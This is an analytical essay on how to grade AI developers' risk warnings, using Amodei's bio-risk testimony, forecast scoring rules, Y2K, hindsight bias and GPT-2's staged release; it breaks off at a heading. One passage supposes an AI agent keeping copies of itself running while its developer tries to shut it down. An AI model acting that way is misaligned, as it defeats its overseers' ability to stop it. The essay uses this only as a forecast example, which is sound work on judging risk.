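Amodei's later summary was vaguer than most of these. In a late 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalled testifying that "we might have serious bio risks within two to three years". This version omits the condition and the reference to the missing pieces, and it replaces "substantial risk" with "might". Almost any worrying test result would confirm it. The compiler should therefore grade the written testimony, which is the most careful version, and list the others under it.

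### Four propositions from the testimony

Two to three years from 25 July 2023 is 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026. Graders should use the later date as the deadline and note whether the proposition was already true at the earlier one. If the compiler had instead used the calendar years Amodei gave in his reply to Hawley, the window would run to the end of December 2026 and would still be open.

"Substantial risk" is harder to quantify. In Wark's survey, 36 per cent of respondents refused to put a number on "substantial portion", and the most common answer from the rest was 20 to 50 per cent. But people also call a risk substantial because the harm would be terrible, and many would use the word for a 10 per cent chance of a mass-casualty attack. A range of 10 to 50 per cent therefore seems fair, though it is a judgement.

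The word "appropriate" makes the condition vague, and guardrails differ between models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already trained its model to be less likely to answer harmful requests and built systems to detect misuse. He also warned that bad actors could build their own AI, steal a model or adapt a freely available one. So the condition can hold for somebody else's model even if it fails for Anthropic's. Guardrails like Anthropic's limit the answers a model gives, but testers can switch them off to measure what it is able to answer.

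The "missing pieces" are hard to grade for a different reason. Amodei gave the Senate only a coarse account of the study and offered the details in private, so outsiders cannot check a model against his list. The criterion has to use a list that specialists draw up before a test. In a 2024 interview, Amodei said that models of that time sometimes gave information beyond what a search engine offers, but not in a way that someone could stitch together from end to end. Filling in all the pieces should therefore mean giving guidance that a person could follow from start to finish.

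| Proposition, due 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026 | Borne out if | Partly borne out if |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Ability.** An AI model can fill in all the missing pieces | With guardrails off, a model gives correct, usable guidance on every step in a test designed by biosecurity specialists | It does so on most of the steps |
| **2. More people.** AI greatly widens the range of people with the technical capability | In a controlled trial, people without specialist training complete a full set of relevant laboratory tasks at least twice as often with AI as without it, by a margin too large for chance | The trial shows a smaller improvement, or one on only some of the tasks |
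| **3. Access.** People outside the developer can get a model with the ability in proposition 1 and no effective guardrails | Such a model is free to download, or testers extract guidance on every step from a public model despite its guardrails | They obtain guidance on most of the steps |
| **4. Attack.** Someone uses AI in a large-scale biological attack | A government or court finds that AI supplied a step the attackers could not have managed without it, and at least 100 people died or fell seriously ill | It finds the same about an attempt that failed or that police stopped |

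A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" an ability does not satisfy proposition 1, and neither does a test by people without the right expertise. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic, which used biosecurity specialists, with a company that he believed had relied on graduate students. Amodei replied that even a test that seems reliable can turn out to be unreliable. Graders should therefore also check whether later work has found fault with the test they are using.

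Amodei did not assert all four propositions. The range of 10 to 50 per cent applies to proposition 1. He said that the ability it describes "could" widen the range of capable people, which under the rule above means 10 to 60 per cent if models gain that ability. Multiplying the two ranges gives 1 to 30 per cent for both happening. The figure for proposition 2 could be somewhat higher, because a model might help many people without filling in every gap.

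Proposition 3 tests whether the condition in Amodei's warning was met, and he gave no odds for it. Proposition 4 is not in the written testimony. The register should include it because many people will remember the warning as a forecast of an attack, but its grade should not count towards Amodei's record. Proposition 4 also depends on proposition 3. If nobody outside the developers could get a capable model without working guardrails, graders should void proposition 4, because the absence of an attack would not show what would have happened without guardrails.

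Some of these thresholds are arbitrary. "At least twice as often" is one reading of "greatly", and a compiler writing in late 2026 could have chosen it with the trial results in mind. Graders should therefore report whether the verdict on proposition 2 would change if the threshold were one and a half times or three times.

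## Calculating a score, and what a missing catastrophe shows

The five grades do not reflect how confident the developer was. If an event does not happen, a developer who gave it a 20 per cent chance gets the same grade as one who gave it 90 per cent, although the second made the bigger mistake. A scoring rule can measure the difference when a warning includes a probability.

The best-known rule is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

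Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower scores are better here too, but there is no upper limit. Suppose a developer gives a 20 per cent chance that hackers using AI will black out a whole country by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives 2 per cent.

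| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Sceptic, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so exaggerating a danger or playing it down makes the expected score worse. For example, if a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q.

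The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on rare events. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 2 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.96, and one who gave it a 0.2 per cent chance gets 0.996, which is almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.2. The logarithmic rule is therefore better at separating forecasts of unlikely disasters, but a single forecast of 0 per cent for an event that then happens makes the forecaster's average infinite.

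A raw score also depends on how hard the questions were. The skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a reference, such as the base rate or a rival:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

A positive result means the forecaster did better than the reference. With the sceptic as the reference, the developer's skill score is 0.33 if the blackout happens and −99 if it doesn't. Despite its size, the negative score is little help in judging who read the evidence better. Even if the developer's 20 per cent was exactly right, there would be no blackout four times out of five, and the sceptic would score better each time.

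Luck matters less over many claims. If a fifth of a long series of such events happen, the developer's average Brier score is 0.16 and the sceptic's is 0.19, so the developer's skill score is about 0.17. If only 2 per cent happen, the developer's skill score is about −1.7. Few developers have made enough numerical forecasts for such a comparison, and verbal warnings are a poor substitute. If "might" can mean any probability from 10 to 60 per cent, a warning that something might happen gets a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.36 when it doesn't.

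### What a quiet period shows

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the outcome favours the developer or the sceptic. It is the probability the developer gave to that outcome divided by the probability the sceptic gave it. If the blackout happens, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.02, or ten to one in the developer's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82, which favours the sceptic only slightly.

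For rarer events, absence shows even less. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a deadly epidemic caused by people at 1.5 per cent and another puts it at 0.3 per cent, which are figures that experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute with and without certain advances in AI. After three years without an epidemic, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.985 / 0.997)³ ≈ 0.96

Someone who at first found the two estimates equally credible should now give the higher one 49 per cent instead of 50. About 190 quiet years (ln(0.1) / ln(0.985 / 0.997)) would be needed to bring the ratio down to one to ten, whereas a single epidemic in the first year would favour the higher estimate by five to one. A critic who points out that three years have passed without an epidemic has therefore given almost no evidence about which estimate is right. Those early years count for even less if the forecaster with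 the higher estimate expects the risk to grow as models improve.

A more confident warning loses much more credibility when no catastrophe follows. Suppose a developer gives the same epidemic a 50 per cent chance within two years, while the forecaster who says 0.3 per cent a year gives it about 0.6 per cent. If the two years pass quietly, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.994, or about one to two, and someone who started with equal confidence in the two views should now give the developer's 33 per cent. In the earlier comparison, the same shift would take 57 years. If four independent warnings like this one all went unfulfilled, the ratio would fall below one to ten. A single unfulfilled warning at 95 per cent would lower it to one to twenty.

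### Scoring the steps before the harm

Settling a dispute by waiting for the final harm may take generations, so scorers need events that happen more often. The most useful are earlier links in the causal chain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how to connect such a link to the final risk. The paper supposes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that a study of how an attack would work in practice also gives significant results. On those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, which would mean about 10,000 extra deaths a year on average.

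It would take about 460 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 0.6 per cent by ten to one. Researchers could test the ten-point rise in a single trial, using harmless substitutes for the pathogen. With about 300 people in each group, they would detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent roughly four times out of five. They would still need historical cases and expert judgement to estimate how laboratory skill affects the risk of an epidemic, and the forecasts in the report were all highly uncertain.

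Attempted misuse and near misses give evidence about the later links. In the earlier example of criminals who imitate bank customers, suppose a bank records 1,000 calls with an AI-generated voice, 50 of which pass the voice check. Staff ring the real customers back and stop all 50 payments. The calls show that criminals have the technology and want to use it, and that only the call-backs prevented losses once the voice check had failed. If a thorough search had found no such calls, that would support a sceptic who thinks criminals have easier ways to steal.

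These counts can rise just because people look harder. A bank that starts looking for fake voices will find more of them even if criminals make no more calls. The scorer also has to define a near miss in advance, including how many safeguards must have failed, or every clumsy attempt will look like one.

### Probabilities of extinction

Warnings of human extinction, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance within a decade, are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to record that one had come true.

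Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to putting any percentage on such risks. According to udn's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, a Taiwanese digest of a Guardian article, she says nobody has given a concrete example of how a superintelligent AI would bring about "doom". She considers the claims unscientific because they can be neither falsified nor verified.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives a related reason for doubt. Forecasters usually get probabilities from past frequencies or a tested theory, and they have neither for extinction by AI. The essay's autumn 2026 repost, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adds that the objection does not apply to forecasting in general, which it describes as valuable.

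Khlaaf is right that nobody can check the final number directly, but people can check whether it is consistent with the forecaster's other numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI could cause extinction only after escaping human control. If they give extinction by 2036 a 10 per cent chance and escape by 2036 a 5 per cent chance, at least one figure is wrong, whatever happens. A forecaster who passes this check can still be far too alarmed or far too calm.

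Intermediate predictions are a better test. Suppose an alarmed forecaster, who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance, and a sceptic both estimate the chance that by the end of 2028 an AI agent will keep copies of itself running for a month while its developer tries to shut them down. The alarmed forecaster says 30 per cent and the sceptic says 5. If it happens, the evidence favours the alarmed forecaster by six to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.36 to one.

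The event should also change the extinction estimate. If the alarmed forecaster thinks extinction would be 25 per cent likely after such an event, the original 10 per cent implies a chance of about 3.6 per cent without it:

0.10 = (0.30 × 0.25) + (0.70 × 0.036)

So if 2028 ends without the event, the forecaster should lower their estimate to about 3.6 per cent, and anyone can check whether they do. The 25 per cent figure remains untested, and Khlaaf's objection still applies to it.

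This method works only if the two sides predict different events before the final outcome. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that disputes over AI doom concern which causal mechanism applies, not the numbers within an agreed mechanism. That makes intermediate predictions more important, because rival mechanisms may lead to different events along the way. It also strengthens Khlaaf's demand for a concrete account of how doom would happen, since without one nobody can say which events to look for.

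### When a warning prevents the harm

So far, the calculations have assumed that the warning itself changed nothing, but people may heed it and so prevent the harm.

Suppose that a quiet outcome was 95 per cent likely if the danger was real and people took good precautions, and 99 per cent likely if there was never any danger. The likelihood ratio is again about 0.96. Because the quiet outcome is almost equally likely under both explanations, a developer who says "our safeguards worked" and a critic who says "there was nothing to fear" both need other evidence.

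The year-2000 computer bug (Y2K) is a good test because some countries prepared much more than others. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Many people predicted that failures on 1 January 2000 would cause severe economic damage. Estimates of worldwide spending on preparations range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*.

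The date then passed with mostly minor faults. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite system. The committee put American spending at $100 billion and judged it necessary.

The economist John Quiggin disagreed. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he compared the English-speaking countries, which had made large efforts, with countries that had done much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italy repaired only critical systems. Countries in Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the bug. Neither Italy nor the Eastern European countries suffered significant failures.

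This comparison is especially useful because some of the warnings were about those countries. In September 1999 the Senate committee reported particular concern about possible breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. The committee thought these countries had not prepared enough, so the condition for the harm seemed to be met. It later called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

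Defenders of the spending offered several explanations:

- **Less reliance on computers.** This may be true of very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older systems should have had more trouble, since old code was the source of the bug.
- **Hidden preparation.** The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that large companies in Italy and Spain did prepare, even though their governments were less active in public. The Senate committee also thought it had underestimated the repairs of the last two months of 1999.
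- **Help from early spenders.** Late starters could copy solutions that others had paid for. Quiggin replies that this fits badly with the claim that every device needed its own detailed check, and that if it was true, Australia should have waited too.
- **Unreported failures.** The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday*, wrote that The Gambia had major problems on the night.

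Hidden preparation is probably the best of these explanations, because it means the cases being compared differed less in preparation than they seemed to. Many small faults could have gone unreported, but a government would struggle to hide a national power cut.

In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips (those built into equipment such as lifts) to fail. By the end of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Quiggin notes that nobody could have repaired such systems without scrapping much of the equipment around them, so the drop probably came from better measurement.

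The other evidence is the lack of serious failures during 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur that year, partly because many organisations' financial year 2000 began in 1999. No one reported the failure of a critical system, and Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That conclusion is a little too strong. If three critical failures had been coming, each with a 35 per cent chance of happening in 1999, there was a 27 per cent chance that all three would happen later. With ten, the chance was only about 1 per cent. The lack of failures in 1999 was therefore strong evidence against widespread failure, but only weak evidence against a few isolated failures.

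Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported that Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the problem, argued that company boards would never have let their firms waste hundreds of millions of dollars. But managers risked blame and lawsuits if they skipped the repairs and something failed, and if they overspent, they could credit the repairs for the quiet outcome. Quiggin thinks these incentives explain much of the spending, so the spending is weak evidence that the danger was as large as people feared.

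The Y2K bug was real, and repairs prevented some faults. Surveys before 2000 found that over 70 per cent of companies had already had problems with it, nearly all of which the public never noticed. The severe disruption forecast for poorly prepared countries did not happen. It is less certain that the United States would have avoided severe disruption without repairs, because it relied more on computers than any other country and no similar country left its systems unrepaired.

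Engineers could have gathered better evidence at the time by copying a sample of unrepaired systems, setting the copies' clocks forward and recording what broke. Similarly, AI developers can test a model with its safeguards switched off and check how many of the requests that the safeguards blocked would have led to usable help.

Sometimes a calculation can show that a harm was never going to happen. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions released it. There is no comparably precise theory for AI.

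### Alleged false alarms in health and the environment

One case can't show how often alarms are false. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted to a health or environmental risk. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. They looked for that evidence first in reviews by international bodies, then in national reviews, then in the scientific literature.

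| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Precaution traded one risk for another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were the American responses to saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease and swine flu. The swine flu case shows how evidence can rule out prevention as the reason a predicted harm did not occur. In 1976, after an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It had vaccinated about 40 million of 200 million people when it stopped, after reports that the vaccine might cause a rare nerve disease. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, including in countries that the American programme could not have protected.

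Cox's main objection, in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), is that the review counted many uncertain risks as real. He was responding to an earlier version of the review, and his examples include treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that their classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might get different numbers.

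The 32 undecided cases could change the total even more. If all of them proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the share of false positives would rise from 5 to 41 per cent. The definition also leaves out alarms that regulators ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but anyone scoring warnings should count that claim as a false alarm.

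Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had already called overreactions, so their figure of four out of 88 shows how often such accusations held up under their criteria. It does not mean that only 5 per cent of all warnings are false.

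## Judging a warning by what was known when it was made

Hansen and Tickner classed the American swine flu programme as a false positive because the disease never came back. Officials in 1976 could not have known this would happen, so the classification doesn't show whether they were wrong to act. To decide that, a scorer has to judge the programme's *ex ante reasonableness*, meaning whether the evidence available at the time justified it.

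It is hard to judge a warning by what was known when it was made if you already know the result. *Hindsight bias* makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* leads people to judge a decision by its result, even when they know the exact odds the decision-maker faced.

### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, which was false for three of the groups.

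Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. A false report of a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that outcome from 21 to 38 per cent. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in each of the 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

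The reports also changed which facts the students thought were important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who had read that the British won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won.

Some adjustment can be sensible. As Fischhoff points out, someone who had seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after seeing them win a fifth. But in his second experiment, he told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and their estimates for it were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, students guessed the answers of others who had not known the outcome, and overshot by 8.7 points. A critic who says a developer "should have seen it coming" is attempting much the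 same task.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a clear effect among 890 people in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, with an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians in *Hindsight Bias*, and a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. The replication database in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a second failure, from 2024, but its title and result are so similar to those of Seda and colleagues that it may be the same study. The bias has turned up in many other settings, so it is probably real, but we can't assume that it always adds ten points.

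### Outcome bias

A critic who knows the correct odds can still judge a decision unfairly because of its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for this by telling participants the odds. Twenty students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8 per cent of patients. His physician chose the operation. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

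The experimenters asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias anyway.

Another of the experiments shows how outcome bias can reward bad reasoning. Participants imagined a fellow student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. In one version, the student drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then from an ordinary deck. After two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the student who lost had made the better second choice, because drawing a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch decks, while drawing a red card is a reason to stay.

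Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the medical result in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They gave the heart operation case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died. The effect was larger than in the original study, but the replication used only this one scenario.

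Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey note that when judges don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result can suggest that the decision-maker had reason to expect it. They add that judges need this inference most when decision-makers have a motive to mislead them. AI developers often keep their test results private, so outsiders can reasonably give some weight to what happened later. The outcome deserves less weight when the developer published more at the time.

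### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how unlikely a harm can be and still justify a precaution. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of that loss that the precaution would prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution. On average the precaution saves p × r × L, so it pays when that exceeds C:

p > C / (rL)

Suppose delaying a release costs $10 million and would prevent 20 per cent of a harm that would otherwise cost $5 billion. The delay would save $1 billion if the harm occurred, so it is worth its cost whenever the probability of the harm is above 1 per cent. A developer who puts that probability at 3 per cent should therefore delay.

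The answer depends heavily on whose costs and losses the developer counts, and on how much the delay achieves.

| Situation (invented figures) | Cost | Loss | Share prevented | Delay pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10m | $5bn | 20% | 1% |
| A rival soon releases a similar model | $10m | $5bn | 2% | 10% |
| Users also lose $40m in benefits from the delay | $50m | $5bn | 20% | 5% |
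| The company counts only the losses it would bear itself | $10m | $200m | 20% | 25% |

A company that considers only its own gains and losses will take too few precautions against harms that fall mostly on strangers. It can also be too cautious if a delay brings it publicity while users and researchers bear most of the losses. A fair judgement therefore counts everyone's losses.

Delay also gives a developer time to test the model. Suppose the delay prevents no harm by itself, but allows a test that detects a real danger 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe models. If the test detects a danger, the developer spends another $50 million on a fix that removes it. With a 0.5 per cent chance of the $5 billion harm, the test prevents $20 million of harm on average. The delay costs $10 million and fixes cost about $2.7 million on average, so the expected net benefit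 of waiting is about $7 million. Under these assumptions, the expected benefit of delay exceeds its cost when the probability of harm is above roughly 0.3 per cent.

The option to wait is valuable because a developer can end a delay at any time but cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Each extra month of delay has drawbacks, though, and needs its own justification.

Waiting for a test makes sense only if the result could change the decision. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman had a 5 per cent chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reached 20 per cent. The available X-ray could raise the probability to about 17 per cent at most, so it was useless. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants still gave the physician positive ratings for ordering the X-ray and negative ratings for skipping it.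 People who judge AI developers may make the same mistake and praise a delay because it looks cautious, even when no finding would have changed the release.

The rule covers actions, not statements. A 2 per cent risk may justify an expensive delay, but it does not justify telling the public that the harm is likely.

### The comparison with negligence law

Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether someone took too little care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered the case of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. He proposed that an owner's duty depends on the burden of adequate precautions (*B*), the probability that the barge will break away (*P*) and the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*). Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

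B < P × L

This is the rule for precautions with r set to 1, as if the precaution would prevent the whole loss. The probability is the one a reasonable person could have foreseen, so the sinking alone does not prove negligence.

But negligence cases reach court only after something has gone wrong, which exposes judges to both biases. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, gives the example of an Italian court that sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison in 2012 for failing to warn of an earthquake that killed about 300 people. Bernstein thinks the court claimed that the group should have known more than it could have. However, prosecutors also accused the group of falsely reassuring the public, which complicates that reading. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014.

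Negligence law is also a one-sided model for scoring AI warnings. A scorer has to ask both whether a developer did too little and whether it did too much, while courts regularly ask the first question but seldom the second.

### A checklist for reasonableness

The table turns these ideas into questions that graders can answer from documents of the time.

| Question | Supports the developer | Counts against the developer |
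|---|---|---|
| What evidence did the developer cite? | Test results or precedents that outsiders can check | Unspecified "internal findings", or evidence that it first mentioned after criticism |
| Which alternatives did it consider? | It explained why a cheaper step, such as release to a few testers, would not be enough | It presented the choice as all or nothing |
| Was the response in proportion? | The probability exceeds C/(rL) on a range of plausible figures | The response pays only on the most extreme estimate of the loss |
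| When would it expire? | A date or test result that would end the precaution or withdraw the warning | No end point |
| Did the developer update? | It changed its view when new evidence arrived, in either direction | It repeated the claim and ignored contrary results |

Graders should look for all the evidence available at the time, including evidence that pointed away from what later happened. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the missed warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor, as saying that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". If graders collect only the evidence that pointed to the actual outcome, any failure to warn or false alarm will look foolish.

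The checklist can also separate the good and bad parts of one decision, whereas someone who looked only at the outcome of the swine flu programme would call all of it a waste. The evidence for the programme was an outbreak at a single army base. Making a vaccine takes months, so starting production early was easy to defend. Vaccinating the whole population before the disease had reappeared is harder to defend, because the government could have stored the vaccine and waited for further cases. Waiting was also risky, because influenza can spread faster than a country can vaccinate. The government stopped the programme when reports of a nerve disease arrived, which counts in its favour under the last question.

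### Graders who do not know the outcome

Telling graders to be fair is unlikely to prevent hindsight bias. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it.

Writing predictions down in advance may not remove hindsight bias either. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a study of 351 researchers who presented posters at conferences. How expected their results seemed to them afterwards was unrelated to whether they had registered their plans beforehand. Fixing the criteria in advance stops graders from changing them later, but graders still know the outcome when they score a warning.

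It is better to use graders who never knew the outcome. One person assembles a file of what the developer and outside experts had said and published by the date of the warning. The file should begin with the developer's stated reasons, since Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions reduced outcome bias. The graders then estimate the probability of the harm, before seeing the developer's figure, and work through the checklist. They answer the question about updating last, from a second file that covers the following months but stops before the outcome.

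Using graders who don't know what happened later works for obscure warnings but not for famous ones, because hardly anyone qualified to grade a well-known AI warning will be unaware of what followed. This problem is easy to avoid with new warnings, because graders can judge their reasonableness immediately. For example, graders could assess Amodei's September 2026 warning about swarms of agents before March 2027, when the period it covers begins, and seal their verdicts until that period ends.

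For older warnings, a scorer can at least measure how much knowing the outcome biases graders. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers tended to judge the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent. A scorer could similarly give two groups of graders the same little-known warning with different outcomes, and tell them the truth afterwards. The gap between the groups' grades would show how far to trust verdicts from people who know the outcome.

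### Can reasonableness excuse every failed alarm?

A developer who warns of a disaster that never happens can always say that the evidence looked worrying at the time. If the developer gave the disaster a 30 per cent chance, its absence proves little, and the developer can use the same excuse for the next failed warning.

The checklist limits this defence. A developer that cited no evidence or set no end point fails the checklist even if its warning comes true, because a developer can be right by luck. Each failed warning should also reduce the credit given to secret evidence, just as it does for confident forecasts.

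The main reply is that a series of warnings has to be calibrated even if each one is excusable. Suppose a developer warns of 20 unrelated harms and gives each a 30 per cent chance. Graders who don't know the outcomes find every warning defensible. About six of the harms should occur, but only one does. If 30 per cent had been right each time, the chance of one or none occurring would be about 0.8 per cent. Exactly one harm is about 55 times more likely if the true probability was 5 per cent than if it was 30 per cent. The developer's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a rival who said 5 per cent every time.

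The developer may have taken the more alarming reading whenever the evidence was ambiguous. Each reading could have been honest, careful and one that sensible people held, so the habit can be seen only across the whole series of warnings.

This test requires warnings with stated probabilities, and preferably many of them. If the developer had said "could" instead of 30 per cent, and meant 10 per cent, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at most one of 20 warnings came true, so that result would be unremarkable. Milder exaggeration is also hard to detect, since a scorer would need about 120 independent warnings to distinguish a true rate of 20 per cent from a stated 30 per cent with reasonable reliability. Warnings that all depend on one assumption, such as rapid adoption of AI agents, would count as little more than one warning.

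The test is weakest for precautions against unlikely disasters. A developer that delays 20 releases, each because of a 2 per cent risk of disaster, has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no disaster even if its estimates are correct and the delays achieve nothing. Graders would need about 150 cases without a disaster to have strong evidence that 2 per cent was too high. Until then, they have to rely on the checklist and on how often tests find the dangerous ability the developer feared.

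## The 2019 warning about GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in a text and could continue a passage coherently for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it could imagine people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam, and phishing messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money.

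OpenAI attached no dates or probabilities to its warning. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a much smaller version with a technical paper. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also admitted that getting a good sample took a few tries and that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

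The next day, The Independent published a stronger claim in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). OpenAI's post does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", but seven years later The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still put it in quotation marks and attributed it to OpenAI. The headline and the post need different tests, because the headline is a finding about GPT-2, while OpenAI had described possible misuse of a type of model and taken a precaution it was unsure about.

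### The staged release

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could study each before the next came out. A version's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Other steps OpenAI took |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Published a technical paper |
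| May | 355 million | 23% | Offered larger versions to research partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Published a report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Such a delay protects the public only until someone else builds a similar model. OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could do this. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

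That month a full-size copy also became public. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling built it using about $50,000 worth of computing from Google. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. They had to reconstruct the training data themselves, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading their dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

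Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example and held back their largest models at first.

### What the partner studies found

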